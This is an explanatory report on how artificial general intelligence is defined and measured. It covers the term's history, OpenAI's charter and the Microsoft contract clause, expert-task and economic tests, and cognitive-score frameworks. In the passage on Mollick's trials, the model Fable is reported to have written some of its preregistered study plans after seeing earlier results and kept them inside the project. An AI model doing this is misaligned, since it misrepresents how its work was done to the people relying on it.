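# Artificial general intelligence as the final stage of AI development: definitions and credibility

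## Where the term AGI came from and what the staged picture claims

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI with broad abilities, usually measured against those of humans. Researchers disagree about which abilities count, which humans to compare against, and whether any existing system already qualifies. Writers usually contrast AGI with narrow AI, which does one kind of task, however well, and cannot apply that ability to other kinds. A chess program, for example, can beat every grandmaster but cannot draft a letter. Writers rank superintelligence above AGI and define it as AI that greatly exceeds humans in nearly all cognitive domains.

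These terms mix how broad a system's abilities are with how strong they are. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, separates the two in Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (2026). A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were, in his view, general but barely articulate.

Companies, researchers and governments commonly describe AI as developing in stages. It began with narrow tools, moved on to generative models and then agents, and will reach AGI next in this account, perhaps followed by superintelligence. The term AGI is much older than this sequence, and the researchers who spread it wanted a name for a project separate from the mainstream AI of their day.

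### The history of the term

The earliest known use of the term "artificial general intelligence" is in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a paper Mark Gubrud of the University of Maryland wrote for a 1997 conference on molecular nanotechnology. He argued that self-replicating factories and advanced AI would make an armed peace between rival states unstable, since a country that began an automated arms build-up slightly late could soon face a rival with twice its forces. He used the term for AI systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed", can take in general knowledge and reason with it, and are usable in "essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that would otherwise require a human mind.

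In *Levels of AGI*, a paper from Google DeepMind, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) read Gubrud's definition as partly about process, because it compares machines with the brain. They object that transformers, the neural networks behind current language models, perform well without learning as humans do. Gubrud had partly answered this objection immediately after giving his definition, when he added that such systems need not copy the brain's design or be conscious. His test was whether they could replace people in tasks such as running a mine, flying an aeroplane or planning a battle. Later writers have sometimes quoted the definition without this context. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), for example, leave out the words "industrial or military" in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, also from Google DeepMind.

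The term spread through a book rather than through Gubrud's paper. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel and his colleague Cassio Pennachin were collecting chapters by people who were trying to build AI with broad abilities, under the working title "Real AI". Goertzel knew the title would annoy colleagues because narrow AI is real AI too, as he acknowledged in *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field* (2013), an interview from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He emailed friends for alternatives, and Shane Legg, who had once worked for him and later co-founded DeepMind, proposed "Artificial General Intelligence". Burnell and colleagues, including Legg, date the suggestion to 2001 and add that Legg did not know of Gubrud's paper. Goertzel, in *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, remembers "2002 or so". The book is dated 2007, and explainers such as IBM's *What is artificial general intelligence (AGI)?*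 begin their account of the term there.

Goertzel was lukewarm about the term "AGI", but he preferred it to the main alternative, "strong AI". That name implied that existing systems, even champion chess computers, were weak, and philosophers already used it for a thesis about whether machines have minds. But he saw two problems with "AGI", and much of the later dispute over definitions is about them. No real system will ever be totally general, he wrote, since each will handle some kinds of problem better than others. He also wrote of "intelligence" that, outside abstract mathematics, "nobody has a totally clear idea what it means".

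The book's opening chapter, *Contemporary Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence* by Pennachin and Goertzel, describes AGI as a program that solves complex problems in many different domains and controls itself autonomously, "with its own thoughts, worries, feelings, strengths, weaknesses". The abilities they require include learning from the environment and from teachers, and getting better at new types of problem with experience. Gubrud had instead asked whether a machine could stand in for a worker or an officer, and had set consciousness aside. The term therefore had at least two meanings before any large company took it up.

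Much AI research at the time presupposed that solving narrow problems in isolation contributes significantly to solving the whole problem. Pennachin and Goertzel thought this was less true than most people believed, because the best way to build one faculty alone often differs from the best way to build it inside an integrated system. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, similarly recalls in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* that researchers who disliked the field's turn towards projects such as the chess computer Deep Blue wanted to return to the field's original goal. Joanna Bryson, who was working in AI at the time, took the term AGI as a pejorative. In her view, it divided the field into people doing meaningful work and everyone else, and she points out that some of the supposedly frivolous work,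 including game-playing, later helped machine intelligence advance.

For some years AGI was pursued mainly by a small group with a doubtful reputation. Pennachin and Goertzel complained that colleagues treated the goal like a perpetual motion machine. When Goertzel and the futurist Bruce Klein held a first workshop in Bethesda, Maryland, in 2006, Goertzel found that many AI researchers had AGI interests, and even projects, that they kept quiet for fear of what their peers would think. Annual conferences followed from 2008. Goertzel deliberately kept them neutral about method, using AGI to name a goal rather than a way of reaching it, because earlier discussions of human-level AI had tended to tie the goal to one favoured approach.

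Companies then adopted AGI as a goal. The article *AGI Defined*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, credits DeepMind and OpenAI with bringing the idea into the mainstream. METR's *AGI*, a memo from an organisation that evaluates AI systems, also cites xAI and DeepSeek among the companies that have said they intend to build it. OpenAI's 2018 charter defined AGI by the economically valuable work it could do. Mitchell notes that when machines kept struggling to handle objects, common definitions dropped physical tasks, and AGI came to mean doing what a person can do at a computer with an internet connection. The term has also taken on broader meanings. Agüera y Arcas told Musser that many people who now use it mean what he would call superintelligence, or are asking whether a machine is conscious.

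The term AGI also appeared in the partnership agreement between Microsoft and OpenAI, where a clause secured Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology only until OpenAI achieved AGI. The two companies dropped the clause in April 2026, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal*, and Microsoft now holds a licence until 2032 however far the technology advances. Less than six months after the clause was dropped, OpenAI suggested that it might have achieved AGI with its new model, Astra.

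### From predicting text to acting as an agent

Most of the present argument concerns generative models, which developers train to produce text, images or other data like their training data. Large language models are the main case.

Training a language model starts with an enormous body of text, which software splits into tokens (words or pieces of words). The model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters. Given the tokens so far, it outputs a probability for every token that could come next. The training software then computes an error, −log *p*, where *p* is the probability that the model assigned to the token that did come next. With natural logarithms, a probability of 0.5 gives an error of about 0.7, and 0.01 gives about 4.6. The software adjusts the parameters slightly to lower the average error, and repeats this across the whole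 body of text. To generate new text, a program picks a token according to the model's probabilities, adds it to the passage and runs the model again.

In Musser's article, Agüera y Arcas argues that predicting the next word well requires rules of grammar and facts about the world, even though nobody types either into the model's parameters. Good guesses about the next word in a chemistry textbook, for example, depend on knowing some chemistry. He therefore considers next-word prediction different in kind from the specialist tasks on which engineers train a chess engine, although it is formally just as specific.

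A model at this stage continues text, which does not always produce a helpful answer. Given a question, it may produce five more questions, because lists of questions occur in its training data. Developers change this with further training, much of it reinforcement learning. The model makes several attempts at a task, a scoring procedure rates each one, and the software adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring kinds of output more probable. For conversation, human raters compare pairs of answers, and developers train a second model to predict the raters' preferences and supply the scores. For mathematics and programming, a checker can compare the final answer with a known solution or run the code against tests. Next-word training supplies the right continuation at every step, whereas reinforcement learning can work with only a score at the end, so nobody has to demonstrate how to do the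 task. However, a person or program must be able to score the result, which is harder for a ten-year business strategy than for a sum.

After all this, the model still only outputs text, images or sound. An agent is a model that has tools and pursues a goal over many steps. To turn a model into an agent, developers add a harness, which is software that supplies the model's tools, memory and instructions. Suppose a user asks for a bug in a program to be fixed. The harness passes the request to the model along with a list of available tools, such as opening a file, editing it or running tests. The model outputs a request to open a file, in a format the harness can recognise. The harness opens the file, appends its contents to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. The model then outputs an edit, and the harness makes it, runs the tests and appends the results. The loop continues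 until the model outputs a final answer or the harness reaches a limit on time or cost. Because a model can process only a limited amount of text at once, the harness may also store notes in a file and reinsert them later as a form of memory.

Much of this is ordinary programming. A speaker at the World Science Festival described the harness as classical AI, made of loops, conditionals and Python interpreters, and credited such additions with most of the progress of the last couple of years. This makes it unclear whether the model or the whole system is supposed to become generally intelligent. Burnell and colleagues recommend testing the whole system, including its built-in tools, because companies often do not disclose the inner workings and because results for a bare model would not show how the deployed product performs. They accept the odd consequence that the intelligence testers attribute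 to a model then depends on its harness, as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator.

### The staged picture and its four claims

The common picture has five stages: narrow AI, generative AI, agents, AGI, and superintelligence. Some versions end at AGI, some leave out the middle stages, and OpenAI has its own five levels. A short version appears in Glenn's *Artificial General Intelligence Issues and Opportunities*, a submission to the United Nations from the Millennium Project, which studies the future. Glenn writes that governments have strategies for narrow AI but have given little attention to AGI, whose initial conditions "will determine if Artificial Super Intelligence will evolve to benefit humanity or not". He assumes the stages will come in this order and questions only whether the outcome will be good.

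Anyone who adopts the full picture makes four claims at once:

- The endpoint can be defined. Some description of AGI is precise enough for informed people to examine a system and agree on whether it qualifies.
- The stages come in a fixed order. Development has to pass through each one before the next, with no skipping and no other way round.
- Current systems are on the way. Further work on generative models, and on the agents that developers build from them, leads to AGI and does not end somewhere short of it.
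- Arrival would matter. Reaching AGI would change the economy, security or something else of comparable weight, enough to be worth preparing for.

People often make these claims together. In May 2024 OpenAI confirmed that it was training a model with new capabilities on the "path to AGI", which implies that there is an endpoint and that the company's own models are on the way to it. Yet each claim needs its own kind of support. Whether AGI can be defined depends on concepts and measurement, while the order of the stages is partly a matter of historical record. Whether present models lead to AGI is a forecast about engineering, and the importance of its arrival depends on what people and institutions would do with it. The claims are loosely connected, since it is hard to check whether a system is on the way to AGI without at least a rough idea of what AGI is, but a person can still hold one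 claim and reject another.

Gubrud defined AGI in the paper that introduced the term, and he thought its arrival would matter enormously. Even without nanotechnology, he wrote, computers that replace human brains would eventually yield a war machine able to run itself. But he thought AI would more realistically pass through "varied and unexpected forms, bypassing human equivalence", than stop at the human level along the way. His description of the technology gives one reason. A machine that merely reproduced human reasoning would also work without tiring, have direct access to databases and fast calculation, and not need twenty years of schooling before it could be copied. Once its reasoning matched people's, it would therefore probably already be more capable than they are.

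## AGI defined by the work it can do

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition is based on the work a system can do, regardless of how it thinks. In the charter, OpenAI also promises to stop competing with another safety-conscious project and start helping it if that project comes close to building AGI first. This would typically apply once the project has a better-than-even chance of succeeding within two years. Keeping the promise would require people to agree on what counts as AGI, but each condition in the definition can be interpreted in more than one way.

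### The conditions in OpenAI's charter

A system could count as highly autonomous because it carries out most of the steps in a job, or because people can leave it alone with the job and rely on the result. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, illustrates the difference. Three language models did the primary drafting, while the researchers gave direction, checked facts and revised. The models would count as highly autonomous if that means doing most of the drafting, but not if it means producing a reliable report unsupervised. The report uses a definition of AGI close to OpenAI's but leaves out autonomy.

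"Humans" could mean people in general or the people who do the work for a living. A model that translates Portuguese contracts slightly worse than a professional translator outperforms people in general, most of whom cannot read Portuguese, but not translators. METR compares AI with professionals, defining AGI as AI that automates the vast majority of non-physical work "at an expert level". That work includes complex projects lasting months, so METR's definition is more demanding than OpenAI's in other respects too.

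Whether an AI can do "most" work depends on whether tasks or occupations are counted. A task is a single piece of work, such as drafting a letter or reconciling an account, while an occupation is a bundle of tasks that employers pay one person to do. In an economy of ten office jobs, each made up of ten tasks that take equal time and earn equal pay, an AI might outperform people at seven tasks in every job and be unable to do the other three. It would then do 70% of the tasks but none of the jobs from start to finish, so it would meet the definition only if tasks were counted.

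An AI that could not do a whole occupation could still replace many of the people in it. If it did most of the work of a firm's ten bookkeepers, the firm could give the remaining tasks to three of them and dismiss the other seven. Tasks are easier to test than occupations. However, a list of tasks tends to leave out the work of fitting them together, such as deciding what to do next or noticing that something needs redoing. An occupation includes that work, but an AI could fail at a whole occupation because of one minor physical duty, such as shaking hands.

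OpenAI's definition makes no exception for physical work, which affects both the task count and the occupation count. If the imaginary economy also had ten manual jobs of ten tasks each, the AI could do none of those tasks because it has no body. It would then do 70 of 200 tasks, or 35%, and fail by tasks as well as by occupations. Excluding physical work can have the opposite effect. If the three tasks the AI can't do in each office job were physical, such as inspecting a building, excluding them would mean the AI could do every remaining task and all ten office jobs.

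Economic value depends on prices, which AI itself can change, so under a definition that uses current prices, a system can fail because AI has made the work it does cheaper. Suppose each of the 100 office tasks earned $10 before the AI arrived. The 70 tasks it can do were then worth $700 out of $1,000, so it passes at the old prices. If competition cuts the price of those tasks to $1 while the other 30 still earn $10 each, the AI's tasks are worth $70 out of $370, or about 19%, and it fails even though its abilities are the same.

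### Expert tasks on a computer

Ethan Mollick, a professor of entrepreneurship who writes the newsletter One Useful Thing, defines AGI as an AI that equals most human experts at "most intellectual tasks you can do with a computer". The AI only has to match the experts, and it is judged on individual tasks, regardless of price. He acknowledges that this definition leaves out physical work, dealing with other people and most actual jobs, in which using a computer is one task among many.

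Mollick applied the definition to Claude Fable 5.2, an Anthropic model he tried before its public launch. Some results were very strong. He asked it to turn a small USB keyboard into a game console, a project for which he knew of no public instructions. Fable read the code of the two apps that control the keyboard, worked out how to operate its lights, knob and joystick, and wrote six playable games, all on the first attempt. From another single prompt, it made a video entirely in code, which he judged to be at the level of a human expert.

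Larger projects exposed weaknesses that are harder to describe. Mollick asked for an enjoyable version of a notoriously difficult literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941. Fable built a website covering the 35 major works on Auden's list, and neither Mollick nor the other AI systems he used to check it found major errors. But the first version was joyless, and the next was a children's game about ringing bells. When Mollick asked why a poem's rhythm or wording mattered, Fable wrote confident readings that ignored Auden's own views. Fable fixed each problem within minutes, but only after Mollick pointed it out.

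Mollick also asked Fable for original research in his own field. Fable estimated that new company registrations rose by about 17% when Colorado cut its filing fee from $50 to $1, and fell by about 17% when the UK raised its fee from £12 to £50. Later records of business activity showed no comparable changes, which suggests that many of the extra companies did little. On a first read, Mollick thought the paper was better than he would expect from second-year doctoral students. However, it ran to 182 pages because Fable responded to every criticism by adding an analysis and never cut anything. Mollick had asked Fable to preregister the study, which means committing publicly to a method before seeing the results, but it kept its plans inside the project and wrote some of them after it had earlier results.

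In the trial closest to OpenAI's definition, Mollick asked Fable to launch a business that would make at least $20,000 a year and take no more than 20 minutes of his time a month. Fable screened 22 ideas and chose a service that would tell equipment sales staff about park and water projects before they went out to bid. It read public agendas from 201 city and county governments to produce the first issues, and estimated its chance of success at 20% to 40%. The plan would have impressed Mollick if a team of his MBA students had written it. He stopped the experiment before the business could take any money, because he worried that customers would get nothing of quality in return. He suspected that a real attempt would need a few hours of human work a week.

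Mollick concluded that Fable was "almost" AGI, or what he calls Jagged AGI, where "jagged" means far above humans on some tasks and far below them on others. His trials are weak evidence about whether the model meets his definition, since he chose the assignments, judged most of the results himself and did not set human experts the same work. No human has fully checked the research paper. But a count of tasks could easily miss the failures he found. Fable did much of the work that can be split into separate tasks well, including the research, design and code, but fell short in recognising that a finished product was dull or far too long.

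### Definitions by economic effect

Some definitions are based on AI's economic effects rather than its abilities. METR gives two examples, $100 billion in profits and 10% growth in world GDP, and traces the growth test to Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft. It also describes a related concept, transformative AI, meaning AI that brings about a change in society comparable to the industrial revolution.

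Profits and GDP are easier to look up than the share of all valuable work a system can do, but they are a poor guide to how general its abilities are. A company could in principle earn $100 billion from a narrow system that chose advertisements very well. A system that could do almost any job might barely affect GDP if regulators kept it out of most professions.

### The contract between Microsoft and OpenAI

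The AGI clause in the agreement between Microsoft and OpenAI gave a definition legal force for several years. In July 2019, Microsoft (2019) announced a partnership with OpenAI and a $1 billion investment. OpenAI (2019) said it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to cover its costs, with Microsoft as its preferred partner for commercialising them. Greg Brockman of OpenAI told Fortune (2019) that the licences would fund the company's efforts to build AGI.

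This arrangement required the companies to define where "pre-AGI" ended. Their contract became public years later as an exhibit in the trial between Elon Musk and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. According to the news item *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed*, they had used the charter's definition almost word for word. The main difference is that the contract replaces "systems" with "a highly autonomous system", so one system must do all the work. The charter's plural might let a collection of narrow programs, each good at one trade, qualify together.

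OpenAI also described AGI, in its 2019 announcement of the Microsoft deal, as a system that could master more fields than any one human, each to the level of a world expert. OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI* uses the term for "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans". A system might meet that last description long before it outperformed people at most paid work, especially if paid work includes physical jobs such as plumbing.

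By late 2023 OpenAI had said that its nonprofit board, which then had six members, would determine when the company had attained AGI, and that Microsoft's licences would not cover the resulting system. Anthony Casey, a law professor at the University of Chicago, told VentureBeat that it was unusual for a board to decide something so specific, though he saw no legal obstacle. He also thought that Microsoft's commercial interests could conflict with those of the nonprofit and lead to a "big dispute". Earlier that year OpenAI had written that the first AGI would be "just a point along the continuum of intelligence", which gave the board little help in deciding when a licence should end.

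OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly added a financial test for AGI in 2023. Simon Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, quotes a report by The Information, which had seen documents that OpenAI gave to investors. It said OpenAI would achieve AGI only when it had systems with "the ability to generate" the maximum profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion in total. The Decoder summarised the same report as requiring systems to actually generate those returns, as well as outperform humans at most commercially valuable work. Under the wording Willison quotes, a convincing forecast of profits might be enough. OpenAI was losing money at the time and did not expect an annual profit until 2029.

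Microsoft reportedly worried that OpenAI would declare AGI too early (Fortune, 2025). In October 2025, OpenAI announced a new agreement under which an independent expert panel would verify any AGI declaration by OpenAI (OpenAI, 2025). The agreement also limited the effect of a declaration, since Microsoft's rights to models and products would last through 2032 and include models built after AGI. But OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft only until the panel verified AGI. Microsoft's exclusive rights also depended on AGI, and its access to confidential research methods would end with verification or in 2030, whichever came first.

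After the change, it was unclear how the panel would work or which definition of AGI it would apply, according to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*. The Decoder pointed out that Altman had called AGI "not a super useful term" a few months earlier. In a joint statement in February 2026, OpenAI (2026) and Microsoft said that the contractual definition and the process for applying it had not changed, but they did not give the definition.

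Two months later the companies amended the agreement again. Microsoft (2026) announced that OpenAI's revenue-share payments would continue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress" and subject to a total cap. Microsoft's licence would no longer be exclusive, and OpenAI could serve its products through any cloud provider. The announcement does not mention AGI. Willison inferred from the phrase about technology progress that the AGI clause was no longer in effect, and other reporters reached the same conclusion. The inference is strong, because the companies had replaced or removed the main commercial terms that depended on AGI. The announcement does not cover access to research methods, which was due to end by 2030 in any case.

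In seven years, Microsoft and OpenAI tried a description of ability, reportedly a sum of money, and a panel of experts as tests for AGI. They ended up using calendar dates, which anyone can check without defining intelligence. This is evidence against using the charter's wording as a legal test, although difficulty with the definition may not have been the main reason for the change. The companies said they wanted greater predictability, and OpenAI gained the freedom to sell through Microsoft's competitors. OpenAI also published new principles in 2026 that put less weight on AGI than the charter had, according to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026).

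### Whether economic value measures ability

The main objection to all these definitions is that economic value depends on markets and how widely people use a system, as well as on what the system can do. The Daily Star column *OpenAI’s AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract* raises the question of whether anyone can measure an AI's performance at most work without deploying it. Legal or ethical concerns may slow its use, and the economic value of many jobs is hard to define. Under a test based on the work an AI actually does, the same model could be AGI in a country that lets it prescribe medicines and do legal work, but not in one that forbids both.

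Sarma and colleagues distinguish technical capability from operational deployment and from the transformation of society. Forecasters can seem to disagree when they are only answering questions about different targets. In the expert survey that Sarma and colleagues cite, the median date for full automation of labour is decades later than the median date for machines that outperform humans at every task.

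The best reason to judge AI by paid work is that it is harder to game than a test. Leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release, meaning the best systems score too close to the maximum to be told apart. Researchers have also found benchmark questions in models' training data, and developers have an incentive to tune models to closely watched tests. Paid work is harder to game because customers bring new problems that aren't in existing tests, and they can stop paying if the work is useless.

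But revenue can also be a misleading measure. A company with few competitors can raise its profits without improving its product, and customers may pay for work they have not checked. For example, a customer might buy a paper like Mollick's 182-page economics paper after a first read, before anyone knew whether the results were right.

A better test would use the economy only to choose and weight the tasks. Testers could give an AI and a group of professionals the same new assignments, taken from real work, and have experts grade the results without knowing who produced them. This would measure whether the AI outperforms people without waiting for companies to adopt it, and using new assignments would make it harder to train for the test. Sarma and colleagues recommend similar precautions, including a continuous supply of new assessments and test sets that developers cannot see. However,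 graded assignments would show little about how an AI performs over months in a job, as its mistakes accumulate and customers complain. Mollick ended his business trial before it could reach that stage.

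## AGI defined by human cognitive abilities

Some definitions of AGI are based on human mental abilities rather than paid work. In *A Definition of AGI* (2025), Hendrycks, Song and colleagues define it as AI that at least equals a well-educated adult in "cognitive versatility and proficiency", meaning the breadth and depth of abilities. The paper's 33 authors include the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Gary Marcus, and Kevin McGrew, a specialist in the theory of human intelligence that the definition relies on. Their definition leaves out economic value. It also leaves out physical skills, because they want to test the mind rather than the body it controls.

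That theory, called Cattell-Horn-Carroll, is the basis of most major intelligence tests. Psychologists developed it through factor analysis, a statistical method for finding groups of tests on which the same people tend to do well. For example, if people who remember long strings of digits also tend to remember long strings of words, a single ability may explain both results. The theory puts general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning below it, and dozens of narrow abilities at the bottom.

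Hendrycks and colleagues derive ten domains from the broad abilities. Each is worth 10% of a total AGI score, and 100% means AGI.

| Domain | What it covers | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, social science, history, culture | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | Recognising letters, comprehension, composition, correct usage | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic, algebra, geometry, probability, calculus | 4% | 10% |
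| On-the-spot reasoning | Solving unfamiliar problems | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | Holding and manipulating information for a short time | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | Retaining new information from experience | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling knowledge fluently, without inventing things | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | Interpreting and producing images and video | 0% | 4% |
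| Auditory processing | Recognising and producing speech, rhythm and music | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | Doing simple mental tasks quickly | 3% | 3% |
| Total | | 27% | 57% |

Hendrycks and colleagues weight the abilities equally because nobody knows which matter most in a machine. In people, scores on reasoning puzzles predict scores on other mental tests well, but they do not assume that this holds for AI. They accept that other weights would be reasonable.

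### How GPT-4 and GPT-5 got their scores

The definition comes with a long list of tasks rather than a fixed exam. Each domain contains narrower abilities, with examples and often a pass mark, and anyone can test an AI on them by hand. An AI can earn full marks for arithmetic by solving more than 95% of a standard set of school word problems, and for science by getting the top grade in American Advanced Placement exams in two of physics, chemistry and biology. Hendrycks and colleagues tested induction, which means working out a rule from examples, with two private sets of Raven's Progressive Matrices, puzzles in which the test-taker completes a pattern of shapes. They presented the puzzles both as pictures and in words, and full marks required a score in at least the 90th percentile of people.

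A score of 100% is a higher standard than the phrase "well-educated adult" suggests. It represents someone who has mastered every area tested. The mathematics domain extends to multivariate calculus, which many graduates never study.

The pass marks also make the scores coarse. For common sense, a model must exceed 85% on one test and 80% on another, with no partial credit, so a small improvement can raise its score from zero to full marks. A model that is better than any human at mathematics earns the same 10% as one that only just passes. Hendrycks and colleagues also expect different graders to arrive at different scores, because some tasks are less precisely specified than others.

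GPT-5 received full marks in mathematics and in reading and writing. A third of its 30-point lead over GPT-4 came from the visual and auditory domains, where GPT-4 scored zero because it could not process images or sound.

Both models scored zero for long-term memory storage. Testers check this ability in a new session with external tools switched off, usually after the AI has had 48 hours' worth of other experiences. Tasks include answering questions about a 3,000-word story, matching names to faces and repeating a phone number. The models' parameters do not change after training, so information from one session carries over to the next only if software feeds it back in.

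GPT-5 therefore has a jagged profile, like the one Mollick found in Fable. Developers often use a model's strengths to cover its weaknesses, a practice that Hendrycks and colleagues call "capability contortions". For example, a developer might make up for a model's lack of long-term memory by including an entire codebase in its input, or for its unreliable recall by connecting it to a search engine. Hendrycks and colleagues consider these workarounds brittle. Very long inputs are expensive to process, and they expect the use of such inputs to fail on tasks that require days or weeks of accumulated context.

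The website on which Hendrycks and colleagues present the definition still listed scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5 in August 2026, and no scores for later models appear to have been published. The listed scores probably do not reflect the abilities of the best current systems. GPT-5 scored 0% for adaptation, the ability to work out an unstated rule from feedback and abandon it when the rule changes. Hendrycks and colleagues relate this ability to ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle environments. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on that benchmark with a standard harness and 99.9% with a proprietary one, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. The definition measures adaptation with a card-sorting test, so these results do not give Astra an adaptation score, but they make another 0% unlikely.

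### How an average can hide a missing ability

Suppose an AI scores 100% in nine domains and 0% in the tenth, long-term memory storage. Its ordinary average is 90%. Its geometric average is the tenth root of the product of the ten scores, which is 0% because one score is zero. The choice of average therefore determines whether the AI counts as almost AGI or as having made no progress toward it.

Hendrycks and colleagues use the ordinary average but warn about this case. An AI that scored 90% but had no long-term memory storage would have a form of amnesia that severely limited what it could do. They therefore recommend reporting the score for each domain as well as the total.

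Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, wants to change the average itself. He objects that the ordinary average lets a very strong ability make up for a missing one, whereas human abilities depend on each other. Reasoning, for example, depends on working memory. He uses a family of averages with an adjustable exponent, *p*. For *n* scores *s*₁ to *s*ₙ, the average is:

((*s*₁^*p* + … + *s*ₙ^*p*) / *n*)^(1/*p*)

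When *p* is 1, the formula gives the ordinary average. As *p* falls, low scores pull the result down further. The result approaches the geometric average as *p* approaches 0, and the lowest single score as *p* falls towards minus infinity. Fourati averages the results over all values of *p* from −1 to 1. On this measure, GPT-4's score falls from 27% to 7% and GPT-5's from 58% to 24%. The 58% is one point above GPT-5's total in the December 2025 version of *A Definition of AGI*.

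These results depend heavily on how zeros are treated. A single zero would make the whole geometric average zero, so Fourati replaces it with a tiny positive number, in effect a millionth of full marks. This gives GPT-5 a geometric average of 16% instead of 0%. Using 1% of full marks would have given about 39%, and using a billionth about 8%. The geometric average also rises sharply when a score moves just above zero. If the AI in the example scored 1% for memory instead of 0%, its geometric average would jump from 0% to 63%, although its users would hardly notice a difference.

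Two versions of GPT-5 scored about 10% and 18% on ARC-AGI-2, a hard test of abstract reasoning. Fourati points out that these results are closer to his 24% for GPT-5 than to 58%. This is weak support for his figure, because benchmark designers can raise or lower all scores by choosing easier or harder questions.

Whichever average is used, a system counts as AGI under this definition only if it scores 100% in every domain, because no domain score can exceed 100%. The choice of average does affect how much progress a system appears to have made, and whether it passes a slightly lower bar. Adam Khoja, one of the paper's authors, gave a 50% chance that a model would score above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030, according to ZDNet Korea's *범용 인공지능, 2028년에 온다*. A model could score above 95% on the ordinary average while missing almost half the marks for long-term memory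 storage.

The geometric average fits the idea of generality better than the ordinary average does, because breadth distinguishes AGI from narrow AI. It also rises more when a serious weakness is fixed. If GPT-5's score for long-term memory storage rose from 0% to 30%, its ordinary average would rise by three points, to 60%, while its geometric average would rise from 0% to about 54%.

But the geometric average treats every missing ability as equally disabling. A deaf scholar could score 0% in the auditory domain and 100% in the other nine, and would have the same two averages as the AI with no long-term memory. Few people would doubt that the scholar was generally intelligent. The AI is much more limited, because it could not learn a job or keep track of a long project. How limiting a missing ability is depends on how many other tasks require it, and neither average takes that into account.

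The geometric average also depends on how finely testers divide cognitive abilities. GPT-5 scored 70% of the available marks for reasoning, but Fourati gets 19% when he applies a weighted geometric average to the parts of that domain. The drop comes from adaptation, which carries only a tenth of the domain's marks. With enough subdivisions, almost everyone would score zero on something. A better rule would set a minimum for each essential ability and allow weaknesses elsewhere, although people would first have to agree which abilities are essential.

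### Google DeepMind's profile of percentiles

Burnell and colleagues avoid the problem of averaging across abilities by not producing an overall score. They divide cognition into ten faculties, of which eight are basic:

- perception
- generation, which means producing text, speech or actions
- attention
- learning
- memory
- reasoning
- metacognition, which means knowing about and controlling one's own thinking
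- executive functions, such as planning and resisting impulses

The remaining two, problem solving and social cognition, require a system to combine the others. Burnell and colleagues recommend measuring speed separately from the ten because it depends partly on hardware and network connections.

They propose to test an AI on a range of tasks for each faculty, some easy for people and some hard. The tasks would ideally be held out, so that developers could not see them or train on them, and an independent third party would check both the tasks and the results. A large sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, equivalent to an American high-school diploma, would then do the same tasks with the same instructions and tools. The sample would otherwise be representative of the population. For each faculty, the testers would report the percentage of people whom the AI outperformed.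 Burnell and colleagues think that earlier efforts lacked robust comparisons of this kind with human performance.

In such a profile, high scores in some faculties do not hide a low score in another. Burnell and colleagues say a system does not match the generality of human intelligence if it lags behind humans in even one faculty. In their view, a system that scored above the human median in all ten faculties would match the cognitive capabilities of at least half the people sampled.

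This is true of each faculty separately, but not necessarily of all ten together. Most people are above the median in at least one faculty, so most would still do better in some faculty than a system only just above every median. If the faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would be below the median in all ten. The real proportion would be higher, because people who are good at one mental task tend to be good at others, but still less than half.

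Burnell and colleagues published the framework in March 2026 with example profiles of three hypothetical systems. They considered existing tests inadequate for measuring real systems. Test coverage had large gaps in metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition, and many of the good tests in other areas were public, so models might have been trained on the answers. The team was working with academics to build private tests.

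### Whether human tests measure the same abilities in machines

Both frameworks borrow from research on people. Someone who does well on a ten-minute reasoning test will probably do well on other reasoning problems. The evidence for this comes from human test-takers, and an AI may pass or fail the same test for different reasons.

Counting the letter "r" in "raspberry", for example, tests a child's spelling. A language model receives tokens rather than separate letters, so the question also tests whether it can recover the spelling from them. Hendrycks and colleagues attribute some of GPT-4's reading and writing failures to this difficulty. Similarly, GPT-5 did poorly on induction puzzles presented visually, although its reasoning in text was close to human level. According to ZDNet Korea, the researchers suspected that the model had trouble seeing the shapes rather than working out the rule.

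Tools cause a similar problem. Burnell and colleagues give the example of a history test in which the AI can search the internet. The score would measure how well the AI searches and would be a poor measure of its memory.

A broader objection is that there may be no reason to grade machines on a human scale at all. In *The Trap of Presumed Equivalence*, Dolgikh (2024) argues that similar behaviour does not show similar cognition, especially when a system has seen enormous numbers of examples. He estimates that ChatGPT's training text contained about 450 billion sentences. A person who read one sentence a second without stopping would read only about 3 billion in a century. A model might therefore produce what looks like reasoning by imitating examples it has seen.

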